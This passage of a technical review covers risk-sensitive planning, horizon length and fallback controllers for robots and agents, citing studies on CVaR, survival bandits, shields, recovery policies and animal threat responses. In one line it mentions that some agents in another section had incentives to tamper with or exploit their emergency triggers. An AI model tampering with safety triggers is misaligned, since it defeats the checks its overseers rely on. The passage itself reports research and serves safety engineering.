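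A risk-neutral agent maximises expected return, the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The short cut has an expected return of 4.95, so this agent takes it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the short cut is worth 0, so the robot takes the main road. At α = 0.5, the short cut is worth 4.4, and the robot takes it. At α = 1, CVaR equals the expected return.

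Exponential utility scores a total reward x as (1 − e^(−βx))/β, which makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. A higher β means more risk aversion. The sure reward that the agent values as much as an uncertain total G is

−(1/β) · log E[e^(−βG)].

For the short cut, this is 4.8 at β = 0.1 and 3.7 at β = 0.5, so only the agent with the higher β takes the main road.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) combines such measures with different ways of discounting. The agent chooses one of six targets on a grid. From nearest to farthest, their rewards are 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a guaranteed 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30. Where there are two possible rewards, they are equally likely. Three levels of risk aversion and two discount curves give six combinations, and each has a different best target. At γ = 0.8, the risk-neutral agent chooses the second target, an agent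 with β = 0.5 the third, and an agent with β = 1.5 the fourth.

Lowering γ to 0.5 in this grid makes both risk-averse agents take more risk. The agent with β = 0.5 now goes for the nearest target, which yields a reward of 40 or nothing. The agent with β = 1.5 gives up the guaranteed reward of 20 for the target that yields 40 or 10.

With exponential utility, heavier discounting also weakens risk aversion. Discounting shrinks the stakes, and for small stakes the utility curve is almost a straight line. Multiplying every outcome by d has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying β by d. With β = 0.5 and the rewards for both routes three steps away, a robot with γ = 0.99 behaves as if β were 0.49 and takes the main road. With γ = 0.5, it behaves as if β were 0.06 and takes the short cut. Moghimi and colleagues prove that for smooth utilities of this kind, preferences over sufficiently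 distant rewards become risk-neutral. Risk aversion under CVaR doesn't fade in this way, because shrinking every outcome by the same factor leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

### A small chance of ruin

The effect of the horizon is clearest when the possible harm is permanent. Suppose that at each step an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that gives 1.5 but has a 2% chance of permanently ending the agent's operation. The risky action adds 0.5 to the immediate reward and reduces the expected value of all later rewards by 2%, so it is worthwhile if those later rewards are worth less than 0.5/0.02 = 25.

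A run of k risky actions is worth 75(1 − 0.98ᵏ) on average, which is 24.9 for 20 actions and 25.9 for 21. The risky action is therefore best exactly when the agent has 21 or fewer steps in view, including the current one.

A planner that always looks 10 steps ahead takes the risky action every time. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, and earns about 65 on average. A planner that always looks 50 steps ahead never takes the risky action and earns 100. Each of its plans ends with 21 risky actions, but it replans before reaching them. If the agent discounts future rewards instead of using a fixed lookahead, it takes the risky action when γ is below about 0.96, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 26 steps.

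All these planners are risk-neutral. Now suppose the agent maximises the CVaR of its total reward over the n steps in view. Compared with a safe action, one more risky action adds 0.5 if the agent survives to take it. If the agent doesn't survive, it misses the full 1.5, and CVaR multiplies the weight of those cases by 1/α. The agent therefore takes the risky action now if

0.5 > (1.5/α)(1 − 0.98ⁿ⁻¹).

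| Steps in view | Risk level at which the agent takes the safe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | α below 0.06 |
| 5 | α below about 0.23 |
| 10 | α below about 0.50 |
| 22 or more | Any α |

With a shorter horizon, the agent must thus be much more risk-averse to behave the same way. If it plans only one step ahead, no amount of risk aversion is enough, because it receives 1.5 in that step whether or not ruin follows.

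As in the earlier hazard calculations, an agent that is ruined here loses only its later rewards. If the reward function also deducts more than 25 at the moment of ruin, even a one-step planner chooses the safe action. A terminal value above 25 for still operating at the end of the plan has the same effect.

### Survival bandits

In the ruin example, the chance of ruin is fixed, but more often it depends on how much battery, money or time the agent has left. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) adds a budget that rises and falls with the payoffs, and the agent must stop when the budget runs out.

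In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use this model to study how a risk-neutral goal can produce behaviour that looks risk-averse or risk-seeking. Their agent maximises its total reward over T steps, but it can never lose more than its current budget b, so a reward R counts as max(−b, R). They call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's shareholders from its debts. The budget and the horizon determine how far limited liability, which makes gambles more attractive, is offset by the prospect of future rewards, which gives the agent a reason to survive.

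With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long horizon, it prefers the action most likely to keep it going, even if the reward is low. With a small budget and few steps left, it chooses the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. The theorems give sufficient conditions for each pattern, so they don't cover every case in between.

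In one simulation, an AI assistant's budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose only 10 either way. The moderate answer is then worth 8 and the extreme answer 9, so the assistant chooses the extreme answer despite a 5% chance of leaving the user very dissatisfied. Over longer horizons, an assistant with a low budget asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. But the horizon may have to be very long. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the assistant stopped choosing the risky answer only when the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

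In another simulation, the choice is between a coin that pays a sure 1 and a coin that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The second coin is riskier and worse on average. But with a budget of 1 and three rounds to play, flipping it first gives an expected final budget of 6.875, compared with 6.5 for starting with the sure coin. With ten rounds, the sure coin is the better start. In an informal trial, three reasoning models from 2025 chose the risky coin in the three-round game and the sure coin in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they chose the sure coin in both.

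### When people care about a longer horizon than the agent does

The person who deploys an agent, called the principal in economics, may bear losses that the agent doesn't count. Raising the penalty for a disastrous outcome doesn't fix this in the survival-bandit model, because an assistant with a budget of 10 counts losses of 100 and 1,000 both as 10. The principal can instead raise the reward for a safe outcome, such as the one that follows a request for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' guarantee that this works applies only if some available action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one.

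The principal may also care about later steps that the agent does not consider because a designer chose a short horizon or because the agent lacks the computing power for a long one. In that case, the principal would have to lengthen the agent's horizon until the safer action became optimal. By the paper's rough estimate, the number of extra steps is inversely proportional to the difference between the two actions' chances of surviving the next step.

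In the ruin example, a risk-neutral agent also has to look further ahead before it avoids the risky action when ruin is less likely. If the chance of ruin is 2%, the agent takes the risky action at planning horizons of up to 21 steps. That limit rises to 41 steps if the chance is 1%, and to 406 if it is 0.1%.

An agent that shortens its horizon in an emergency creates this mismatch deliberately, possibly when it has little battery or time left. The model predicts gambling when the budget is small and the horizon is short. But it assumes a single resource, known probabilities and perfect planning. It also depends on limited liability, which does not apply if the agent's reward function counts losses in full.

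### Plans that the agent later abandons

If shortening the horizon makes agents bolder, a designer might prefer to make them more risk-averse. But some risk measures produce plans that the agent will not follow, because the plans are not time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if, at every later stage, the rest of it is still optimal given what has happened so far.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second choice. There, going right gives 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Seen from the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the cases that reach the second choice. Going left there raises their average from 0 to 0.7, so the agent plans to go left. When it arrives, it applies α = 0.1 again to the remaining outcomes. The worst tenth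 of the outcomes on the left is now −2, so the agent goes right.

The agent could instead stick to its original plan by adjusting α. At the second choice, α would rise from 0.1 to 1, because every case that reaches this choice already belongs to the worst tenth. This "precommitted" agent becomes less risk-averse after bad luck.

Alternatively, the agent can apply CVaR at each step to the CVaR values of the next step. This "nested" version is time-consistent, but caution accumulates from step to step. In an extended version of the example, both actions at the second choice carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5. The nested agent treats this outcome as certain and accepts a sure loss of 4 at the start to avoid it. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that nested measures are harder to interpret.

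Gagne and Dayan compared the three versions on a grid with a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 2 for taking the exit and a penalty of 15 for falling into a lava pit. The agent was twice as likely to slip towards the pit when moving towards the goal as when moving towards the exit. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every position. The agent that reapplied the same α at each step set out for the goal but gave up if it slipped. The nested agent headed for the exit from the start.

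Time consistency is not enough to recommend a policy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct nested risk measures that make a given policy time-consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better.

These results matter for alarms because an emergency is often a run of bad luck. If the original plan allowed for this emergency, an agent precommitted to that plan would now take more risk than its original α suggests, whereas an alarm that lowers α makes the agent take less. But an alarm that brings new information, as with the software agent's corrupt copies, is a good reason to replan.

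### Simulations that vary the horizon or the risk level

Recent simulations test the two settings in robots. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, varied the horizon of a safety filter for a four-legged robot. Several neural networks predicted whether the robot would stay upright over the next H steps. The filter combined their predictions using CVaR, which emphasises the most pessimistic ones, and corrected actions that made a fall more likely. The researchers trained the networks on flat ground, then tested the robot with stronger pushes and uneven terrain.

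A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With shorter horizons, the filter missed falls that developed over several steps. At 50 steps, it intervened too often, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to predict distant failures. The networks fitted their training conditions too closely and overestimated the risk of failure in new ones.

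Too much risk aversion can also cause failures. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, tested a simulated boat among ten obstacles and eight vortices that it could not observe. A standard agent, trained to be risk-neutral, reached its goal in the following shares of trials:

| Risk level during the test | Success rate |
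|---|---|
| α = 1 (risk-neutral) | 73.3% |
| α = 0.75 | 67.3% |
| α = 0.5 | 43.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 17.3% |
| α lowered near obstacles | 74.0% |

At α = 0.25, the agent ignores three-quarters of the outcomes it predicts, including most of the ones in which it succeeds. The mismatch with its risk-neutral training might also have hurt its performance, but an agent trained with varied risk preferences did even worse at this level, succeeding only 8.7% of the time. The second agent did best, at 86.7%, when it gave bad outcomes somewhat more weight without discarding the others.

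Lowering α near obstacles made no clear difference for the standard agent, because success rates varied by eight or nine percentage points between sets of trials. In a second test, with an indoor drone, the drone succeeded 63.3% of the time with the same rule and 70.2% with the best fixed level of α.

*DiffCVaR* (2026) trains an agent to adjust the risk level of its safety constraints as it moves. Among 30 obstacles, more than in training, the agent succeeded in 88.2% of trials, compared with 40.4% to 48.2% for three other methods. Its trips took more than twice as long, which could be dangerous for a robot crossing a road.

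Changing the risk level often may also make learning harder. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) derives limits on how much a learner can lose while its CVaR level changes, and those limits depend on how much the level varies.

### What to change when the alarm goes off

If the agent can still predict the consequences of its actions and the main danger is a rare but lasting loss, the designer should raise its risk aversion and keep the horizon unchanged. In the ruin example, α = 0.1 is enough to make a 10-step planner choose the safe action. The boat results suggest using moderate settings and testing them in the situations that trigger the alarm.

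*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated insulin dosing. Its controller predicts each dose's chance of causing harm soon. As that chance rises, the controller shifts from the most optimistic of several long-term value estimates to the most pessimistic. It excludes doses above a risk limit, but if every dose exceeds the limit, it chooses the least risky. Over 14 days, blood sugar stayed in the target range 82.0% of the time for virtual adults and 71.6% for virtual adolescents, the highest figures among the methods compared. Some other methods prevented low blood sugar better but allowed more high blood sugar.

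A shorter horizon makes sense if the agent's predictions become unreliable after a few steps, as they did for the four-legged robot, and if a terminal value or a recovery set accounts for what happens beyond the horizon.

Shortening the horizon while lowering α can cancel the benefit of the added risk aversion. In the ruin example, an agent with a 50-step horizon and α = 1 always chooses the safe action. If an alarm cuts the horizon to two steps and lowers α to 0.1, the agent starts taking the risky action. A designer who needs both changes has to ensure that the harm still falls within the shorter horizon, then choose α for that horizon. At two steps, α would have to be below 0.06.

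The agent's risk aversion and planning horizon can both stay the same if the original plan already allowed for the emergency, or if a separate controller takes over, as in the training method Recovery RL.

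## Proofs and trials with robots: fallback controllers and recovery policies

A separate controller can rescue a robot only if it takes over early enough, and braking is a simple example. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If it projects its current course one second ahead and brakes when the projection reaches an obstacle, it starts braking 20 m away and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. If it projects two seconds ahead, it starts braking 40 m away and stops just in time.

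Faster vehicles have to look further ahead. At speed v and braking deceleration a, a vehicle needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, a distance it would cover in v/(2a) seconds at constant speed. If a is 5 m/s², the vehicle needs one second of lookahead at 10 m/s, two at 20 m/s and three at 30 m/s. At 20 m/s, an alarm meant to prevent a crash would cause one if it cut the lookahead from two seconds to one.

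### Recursive feasibility

Planning its braking does not help the vehicle if it still plans only one second ahead. Like the delivery robot's planner in the first section, its planner can accept a plan that ends just short of the obstacle, with the vehicle moving too fast to stop before hitting it.

This planner lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a safe plan at one step guarantees a safe plan at the next. Engineers usually obtain it by requiring every plan to end in a recovery set. For this vehicle, the set contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, v²/10.

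The proof builds each new safe plan from the previous one. After the vehicle carries out the first step of its plan, the remaining steps are still safe, but the plan is one step too short. Its last state lies in the recovery set, where a known controller can keep the vehicle for another step. Adding that step gives a safe plan of full length that again ends in the recovery set. The same argument applies at every later step, so the planner always has a safe plan available, though it may find a better one.

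With this condition, one-second plans are long enough at any speed. If the vehicle is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, it may drive on for one more second, because it will still be able to stop in the remaining 40 m. After that, the only plan that ends in the recovery set is full braking. The vehicle is then 22.5 m, 10 m and 2.5 m from the obstacle after each of the next three seconds, and it stops at 0 m after the fourth.

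The engineer does the long-range calculation in advance by defining the recovery set, but the vehicle still needs long-range information to use it, because it must detect whether the road is clear for its whole stopping distance. If fog limits its view to 30 m and it treats everything beyond as blocked, it can drive no faster than about 17 m/s. A recovery set therefore restricts a robot in ordinary operation as well as in emergencies.

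### Fallbacks that keep working on the task

A fallback that only stops the robot can leave it stuck. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares such a fallback with one that plans a way around the danger. Both are shields, programs that check each action a learned policy proposes and replace it if necessary.

The shield simulates the proposed action, then simulates a backup controller, such as full braking, from the resulting state. If the backup controller would bring the agent to safety, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, in an older method called model predictive shielding, the backup controller takes over. The dynamic version instead searches for a short sequence of actions that earns as much reward as possible, including a learned estimate of the long-term value at its end. The backup controller must be able to bring the agent to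 safety from every state along the way. The agent takes the first action and repeats the check at the next step. If the search finds no such sequence, the backup controller takes over.

On eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the older shield intervened 124.1 times per episode on average and the dynamic one 24.7 times. In one task, two thick, rotating walls with small gaps surrounded the goal. The older shield pushed the agent back whenever it tried to pass the first gap, and by the end of training the agent could not get through in most runs. The older shield intervened about 240 times per episode in this task, compared with 24 for the dynamic one. Both shields rule out collisions by construction, so the older one was safe in this task but nearly useless. Three methods that discouraged collisions during training, without a shield, did not earn a positive return on any of the eight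 tasks, and their agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The experiments also varied how far ahead the dynamic shield searched. A one-step search did not work and, as the first section described, nine steps were no better than five in the long run. The safety check was the same at every search length. With a recovery condition in place, search length affected how well the agent did its task but not whether it crashed.

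A theorem in the same work helps explain why searching a few steps ahead can be enough. If the search is thorough, an agent that takes the dynamic shield's action instead of the best possible one loses an average reward of at most 2εγⁿ, where n is the number of steps searched, ε is the largest error in the learned value estimate, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, extending the search from one step to nine lowers this limit by only about 8%, whereas halving ε halves it.

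All of this requires an exact model of the agent and its surroundings, with no randomness. The search also took 0.4 seconds per step on average when the shield intervened, and a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time. The code was unoptimised, so a better implementation could shorten the delay.

### A fallback that works without the failed sensor

An exact model is little help to a robot that no longer knows where it is. Fallback-Safe MPC, the controller in the first section's example, addresses this problem for a drone by always keeping a landing area within reach. The drone normally finds its position with a neural network that processes camera images. If the network fails, the drone can rely only on simpler measurements, such as speed and tilt, which are not enough to complete its trip.

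Sinha and colleagues therefore also require that a controller be able to keep the drone in the recovery set using only the simpler measurements, in any wind within known limits. A drone that has landed in a field meets this requirement because its controller only has to leave the motors off.

At every step, the planner computes two plans that share a first action. One continues the task. The other is the fallback plan, which uses only the simpler measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any gust of wind within the limits and any position error up to a tolerance the designers choose. The drone carries out the shared first action. If the alarm goes off at the next step, the drone follows the rest of the stored fallback plan, which is still valid because the drone has just completed that plan's first step.

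Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone never breaks its safety limits, provided that a fallback plan exists at the start and the position error stays within the tolerance until the alarm goes off. The second condition makes everything depend on the alarm. To calibrate it, they collect test runs in which they know the true position, and record the anomaly score at the moment when the error first exceeds the tolerance. They then set the alarm so that the chance of missing such a failure is at most

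δ + 1/(m + 1),

where δ is a number the designer chooses and m is the number of test runs that contained a failure. To keep this total at 5%, the designer needs more than 19 runs with a failure, and to keep it at 1%, more than 99.

The limit holds for a neural network of any complexity, but only if conditions in use match those in the test runs. Otherwise, the chance of a missed alarm can rise by as much as the statistical distance between the two sets of conditions, which designers usually can't measure. The guarantee therefore covers unfamiliar conditions only if the designers have already sampled conditions of that kind.

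The researchers first tested the controller on a simulated drone with a perfect alarm. In one trial, the drone's vision failed as it was landing. Fallback-Safe MPC broke off the landing and flew the drone away, while a controller that assumed vision would always work crashed the drone. In another trial, the drone had to cross a road without landing on it. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed the drone, and crossed only when it had found a plan to reach a site on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after vision failed brought the drone down on the road.

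A third test included the calibrated alarm. In a realistic flight simulator, an aircraft had to taxi along a runway without straying more than 6 m from the centre line. Its network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the weather could worsen during a run. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which the alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop, it would have left the runway without the alarm.

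### Keeping options open while a slower system decides

AESOP, described in the first section, uses a language model to judge whether an anomaly matters. The model may take several seconds to answer, and AESOP has to allow for that delay. If the drone continues on its course in the meantime, it may pass the last point from which it could have reached a landing site.

The fast detector has to run continuously, so it uses a much smaller model that works from a description of the scene. In text-based tests, its accuracy depended more on the variety of objects and situations in its store of past observations than on the store's size. When the store was varied enough, the detector was more accurate than GPT-4 at judging whether a scene was unusual.

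Before any alarm, the controller plans a route for the task and routes to one or more recovery sets, such as a car park and an open field. All the routes start with the same action. The routes to the recovery sets must also be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. If the detector raises an alarm, the drone can wait K steps for the language model's answer and still be able to reach any of the recovery sets. It then flies to the one the language model has chosen, or resumes its task.

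The drone keeps replanning while it waits, but the deadline for reaching a recovery set stays fixed. Each new plan is one step shorter than the last, so AESOP's planning horizon shrinks after an alarm. The drone still plans cautiously, because every plan must end in a recovery set. In simulation, the planned escape routes slowed the drone and took it lower during the first K steps, which left time for the language model to answer.

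Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches whichever recovery set the language model chooses within one step of its original planning horizon. The proof assumes that the model of the drone's motion is exact and that the language model answers within K steps. The drone reached the chosen recovery set in all 500 simulated scenarios. Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not account for the wait for the language model's answer, succeeded in 23%, and a controller that planned its escape only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. Success meant only reaching the chosen set, so the other runs did not necessarily end in a crash.

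The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. Queries sent over a network from a drone's onboard computer took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. At 2.5 m/s, the average speed in the simulated example, a drone would fly 47 m in 18.9 seconds. The trial with a real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo. When another drone was already on the landing pad, the test drone diverted to a second pad, and when both pads were occupied, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the detector, but the language model correctly let the drone land.

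The proof doesn't cover the language model's judgement. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 recommended a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Current models would probably do better, but the aircraft still returns to its task whenever the model dismisses a dangerous anomaly.

The detector can also fail in new places. In a driving simulator, a version that compared camera images directly gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. The rate rose to 57% when its store of past scenes came only from routes without staged hazards, because the detector reacted to slight differences in the scenery.

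### Learning where the danger lies

For many tasks, nobody can write down a recovery set in advance. If a robot arm has to pull one block from a group without toppling the others, no simple formula like v²/10 separates the safe movements from the unsafe ones. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, have the robot learn the difference from examples of failure. Before the main training, they collect data in which the robot deliberately goes wrong, for instance by heading for the nearest wall. A neural network then learns to estimate the risk of each action:

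risk = c + (1 − c) · γᵣ · (expected risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint, such as touching a wall, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γᵣ applies only to danger and is separate from the task's discount factor, γ.

The robot has two policies. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the estimated risk of that action is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead, and its only goal is to reduce the risk. (Thananjeyan and colleagues use "recovery set" for the risky actions that trigger this policy, which is the opposite of the meaning here.)

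The danger discount γᵣ determines how early the recovery policy can take over. If a collision is certain k steps from now, the estimated risk is γᵣᵏ. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over at most 5 steps before the collision if γᵣ is 0.8, and at most 23 steps before if γᵣ is 0.95. The vehicle in the braking example has to react two seconds ahead, which is 20 steps if each step lasts a tenth of a second, so it would brake far too late at γᵣ = 0.8. But when the researchers set γᵣ too high, the network assigned high risk to so many states that it could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. The safety filter that Ju and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot had a similar problem, intervening too often when it looked 50 steps ahead.

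Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, including mazes and the block task, and on a surgical robot. The robot had to use camera images to guide the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. They measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. In simulation, this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as for the next best method. On the surgical robot it was 3 times as high, though each method had only three runs on the robot. The method needed pretraining on the examples of failure. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but performance was much worse with none.

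The robots still violated constraints, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. The risk estimate had detected the danger, but the robot could not escape it. On the block tasks, the recovery policy worked much better when it planned several steps ahead with a learned model than when it reacted only to the current state. The researchers suggest that planning made up for errors in the risk estimate. If so, the recovery policy benefited from looking further ahead when a simple horizon switch would have shortened its planning horizon.

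A learned risk estimate is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, which may include emergencies. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a network therefore estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The recovery policy is trained in advance on 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task, because a robot learning by trial and error so close to failure might break something.

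The table shows the average number of unsafe events during training, such as dropped objects or excessive force.

| Task | No recovery policy | Risk trigger only | Risk or uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack (simulated) | 270 | 234 | 154 |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 450 | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 56 | 32 | 15 |

Each method had three three-hour training sessions on the real robot. Adding the uncertainty trigger halved the robot's unsafe events and raised its final success rate from 66% to 83%, so the extra caution didn't prevent it from learning the task. The network detected 82% of failing attempts at the USB task in familiar conditions, but only 57% with unfamiliar objects nearby and the cable in a different position.

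### Returning to normal control

Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal control, so the aircraft stays where it stopped. In Recovery RL and SEVI, the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes the check. This can happen after a single step, and the next proposal may fail the check again. Shithil and Liu report this repeated switching near the edge of failure, mostly early in training, and name better switching as future work.

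The usual remedy is hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback mode, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, use hysteresis in a small wheeled robot that drives among pedestrians. They trained a normal policy, froze it and recorded 50,000 simulated trips. A network learned from these trips to score the danger of a collision within the next four seconds if the normal policy stays in control. The recovery policy takes over when the score reaches 0.634 and returns control when it falls to 0.317. Between these values, the current policy stays in control.

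Hysteresis prevents rapid switching, but it can keep the robot in fallback mode for a long time. If the score stays at 0.4 in a steady crowd, the recovery policy keeps control even though that score would not have triggered it.

A low danger score also doesn't ensure that the normal policy can finish the trip. The recovery policy might steer the robot into an empty corner that the normal policy can't get it out of. Feng and colleagues therefore penalise failed returns during training. If the normal policy regains control and the trip then ends in a collision or runs out of time, the recovery policy loses 4 points, plus another 12 for the collision or 4 for running out of time. Lowering the danger score from 0.634 to 0.317 earns it only about 0.3 points.

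These penalties act like a terminal value for the fallback mode. The points for lowering the danger score each depend on a single step, but the penalties make the recovery policy also account for what happens after it gives up control. They address a problem from the section on avoiding and exploiting the switch, where a robot planning at γ = 0.5 either stayed in emergency mode indefinitely or left before the danger had passed.

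In 90 simulated trips through a hospital-like building, adding the recovery policy reduced collisions from 23 to 12 but increased timeouts from 5 to 9. A conventional planner had 3 collisions but timed out on 55 trips, so choosing a controller by collision counts alone would be misleading.

The team then tested a real robot in corridors, offices and reception areas, without retraining it. With the recovery policy, collisions fell from 5 in 24 runs to 1, while late runs rose from none to 3, all of which eventually reached the goal. Even if the policy had no effect, a gap in collisions at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the simulation provides stronger evidence.

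Another weakness of the return rule is that the danger score may be wrong during recovery, when it determines whether to return control. The score comes from trips under the normal policy, but the recovery policy may take the robot into states that the normal policy never visited.

### Conditions that an emergency can break

Each of these robots either switched to a separate safety goal or kept a recovery condition while working on the task. None of the trials therefore directly tested the simplest horizon switch, in which a robot responds to an alarm by pursuing the same goal over a shorter horizon with no safety condition. The nearest comparisons are the two drone controllers that looked for an escape only after something had gone wrong, and both did badly.

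The proofs also require a correct model of how the robot moves, or at least known limits on the model's errors. On a wet road, the vehicle in the braking example might brake at only 2.5 m/s², and it would then need 80 m to stop. If its recovery set was computed for 5 m/s², it starts braking at 40 m and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, the same speed as with full braking and a one-second projection. Slippery ground is also a likely reason for an alarm, so the model may be wrong in the situations where the robot depends on it. A designer can assume weak braking at all times, but the vehicle must then drive more slowly everywhere.

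An attempt to insert the USB plug lasted at most 12 seconds, and the wheeled robot had 45 seconds for each run in the real building. Trials this short cannot reveal harm that develops over hours, or whether a robot would gather resources between alarms. The robots also had no evident incentive or means to tamper with their triggers, unlike some of the agents in the section on avoiding and exploiting the switch.

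Most importantly, a recovery set has to exist. In the taxiing simulation, a stopped aircraft was safe because the only danger was leaving the runway. The wheeled robot is not safe when it stops, because someone may walk into it. It also cannot outrun pedestrians, since its top speed is 0.22 m/s and its predictions allow for pedestrians moving at up to 0.70 m/s. A recovery policy can make a collision less likely in a crowded corridor, but it cannot take the robot to a state that is safe indefinitely. An automated car that stops in moving traffic has the same problem at much higher speeds.

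## Laboratory studies of people and animals under threat

The robot trials did not test the simplest horizon switch, but animals and people sometimes make a similar switch. They change how they make decisions as a threat approaches, and researchers can measure this change by tracking movement, brain activity and money lost. Some of these experiments also suggest when a quick reaction is enough and when survival depends on planning ahead.

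### The threat-imminence continuum

The psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that an animal's defences depend on how close it is to being caught. Their "threat-imminence continuum" runs from safety in the nest through three stages of defence. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes these stages in rats.

Before an encounter, the rat has left safety but has not detected a predator. It becomes more watchful and changes how often and how much it eats. In experiments where rats received rare, random shocks while foraging, they ate fewer but larger meals, which kept their weight up. When shocks became more likely, the rats ate less overall and lost weight.

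After detecting a predator, the rat usually freezes, often in a corner or against an object. At contact, it jumps, screams and struggles.

Only the behaviour at contact looks like planning with a very short horizon. A larger meal benefits an animal over hours, and people also stock up when a threat is still distant. Smith and colleagues cite a study of shoppers during the COVID-19 pandemic in which those who felt more threatened bought more per trip and shopped less often. An agent that copied this pattern would gather more resources at the first sign of danger, but designers want a short horizon to have the opposite effect.

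Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, use a formula from the ecologists Lima and Dill for an animal's chance of being killed:

1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the chance that a meeting is fatal, and T is the time spent at risk. If an animal meets a predator once every ten hours on average and has a 20% chance of dying each time, five hours of foraging carry about a 10% risk of death. The animal can reduce T by making fewer trips, and it can reduce d, and therefore the hazard rate αd, by freezing or fleeing.

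### From planning to fixed reactions

Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan (2016), in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, propose that an animal stops planning as a threat gets closer because two controllers compete to determine its behaviour. The goal-directed controller simulates each available action and compares the likely outcomes. The Pavlovian controller learns how bad a stimulus is and triggers the same innate reaction to it every time. The Pavlovian controller gains influence as the threat gets nearer and as the animal's control over the threat falls. Rigoli and colleagues measure control in a given situation as the difference in value between the best and worst actions.

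In one of their simulations, a rat sees a red or a black cue and can press a lever, pull a chain or do nothing. After the red cue, pressing the lever always prevents a shock. After the black cue, pulling the chain prevents it 20% of the time. The rat's innate reaction is to freeze, which never prevents the shock. The simulated rat learned to press the lever after the red cue, but after the black cue it increasingly froze and so lost its 20% chance of avoiding the shock. The resulting shocks made the cue seem worse, which led to more freezing.

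The goal-directed controller in these simulations looks only one step ahead, so the rat's planning horizon cannot get shorter. The change is in whether the rat compares its options at all. In a robot, the equivalent would be a fallback mode that follows a script.

Defensive reactions in mice are flexible and depend on what the animal knows about its surroundings. *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* (2017) reports that mice fled from a threatening sound in every trial when they were outside their shelter, but in only 6% of trials when they were inside it. They fled quickly because they had already worked out the location of a safe place, much as an engineer computes a recovery set before a recovery policy needs it. *A Behavioral Assay for Investigating the Role of Spatial Memory* (2018) reports that mice freeze instead when they know of no shelter.

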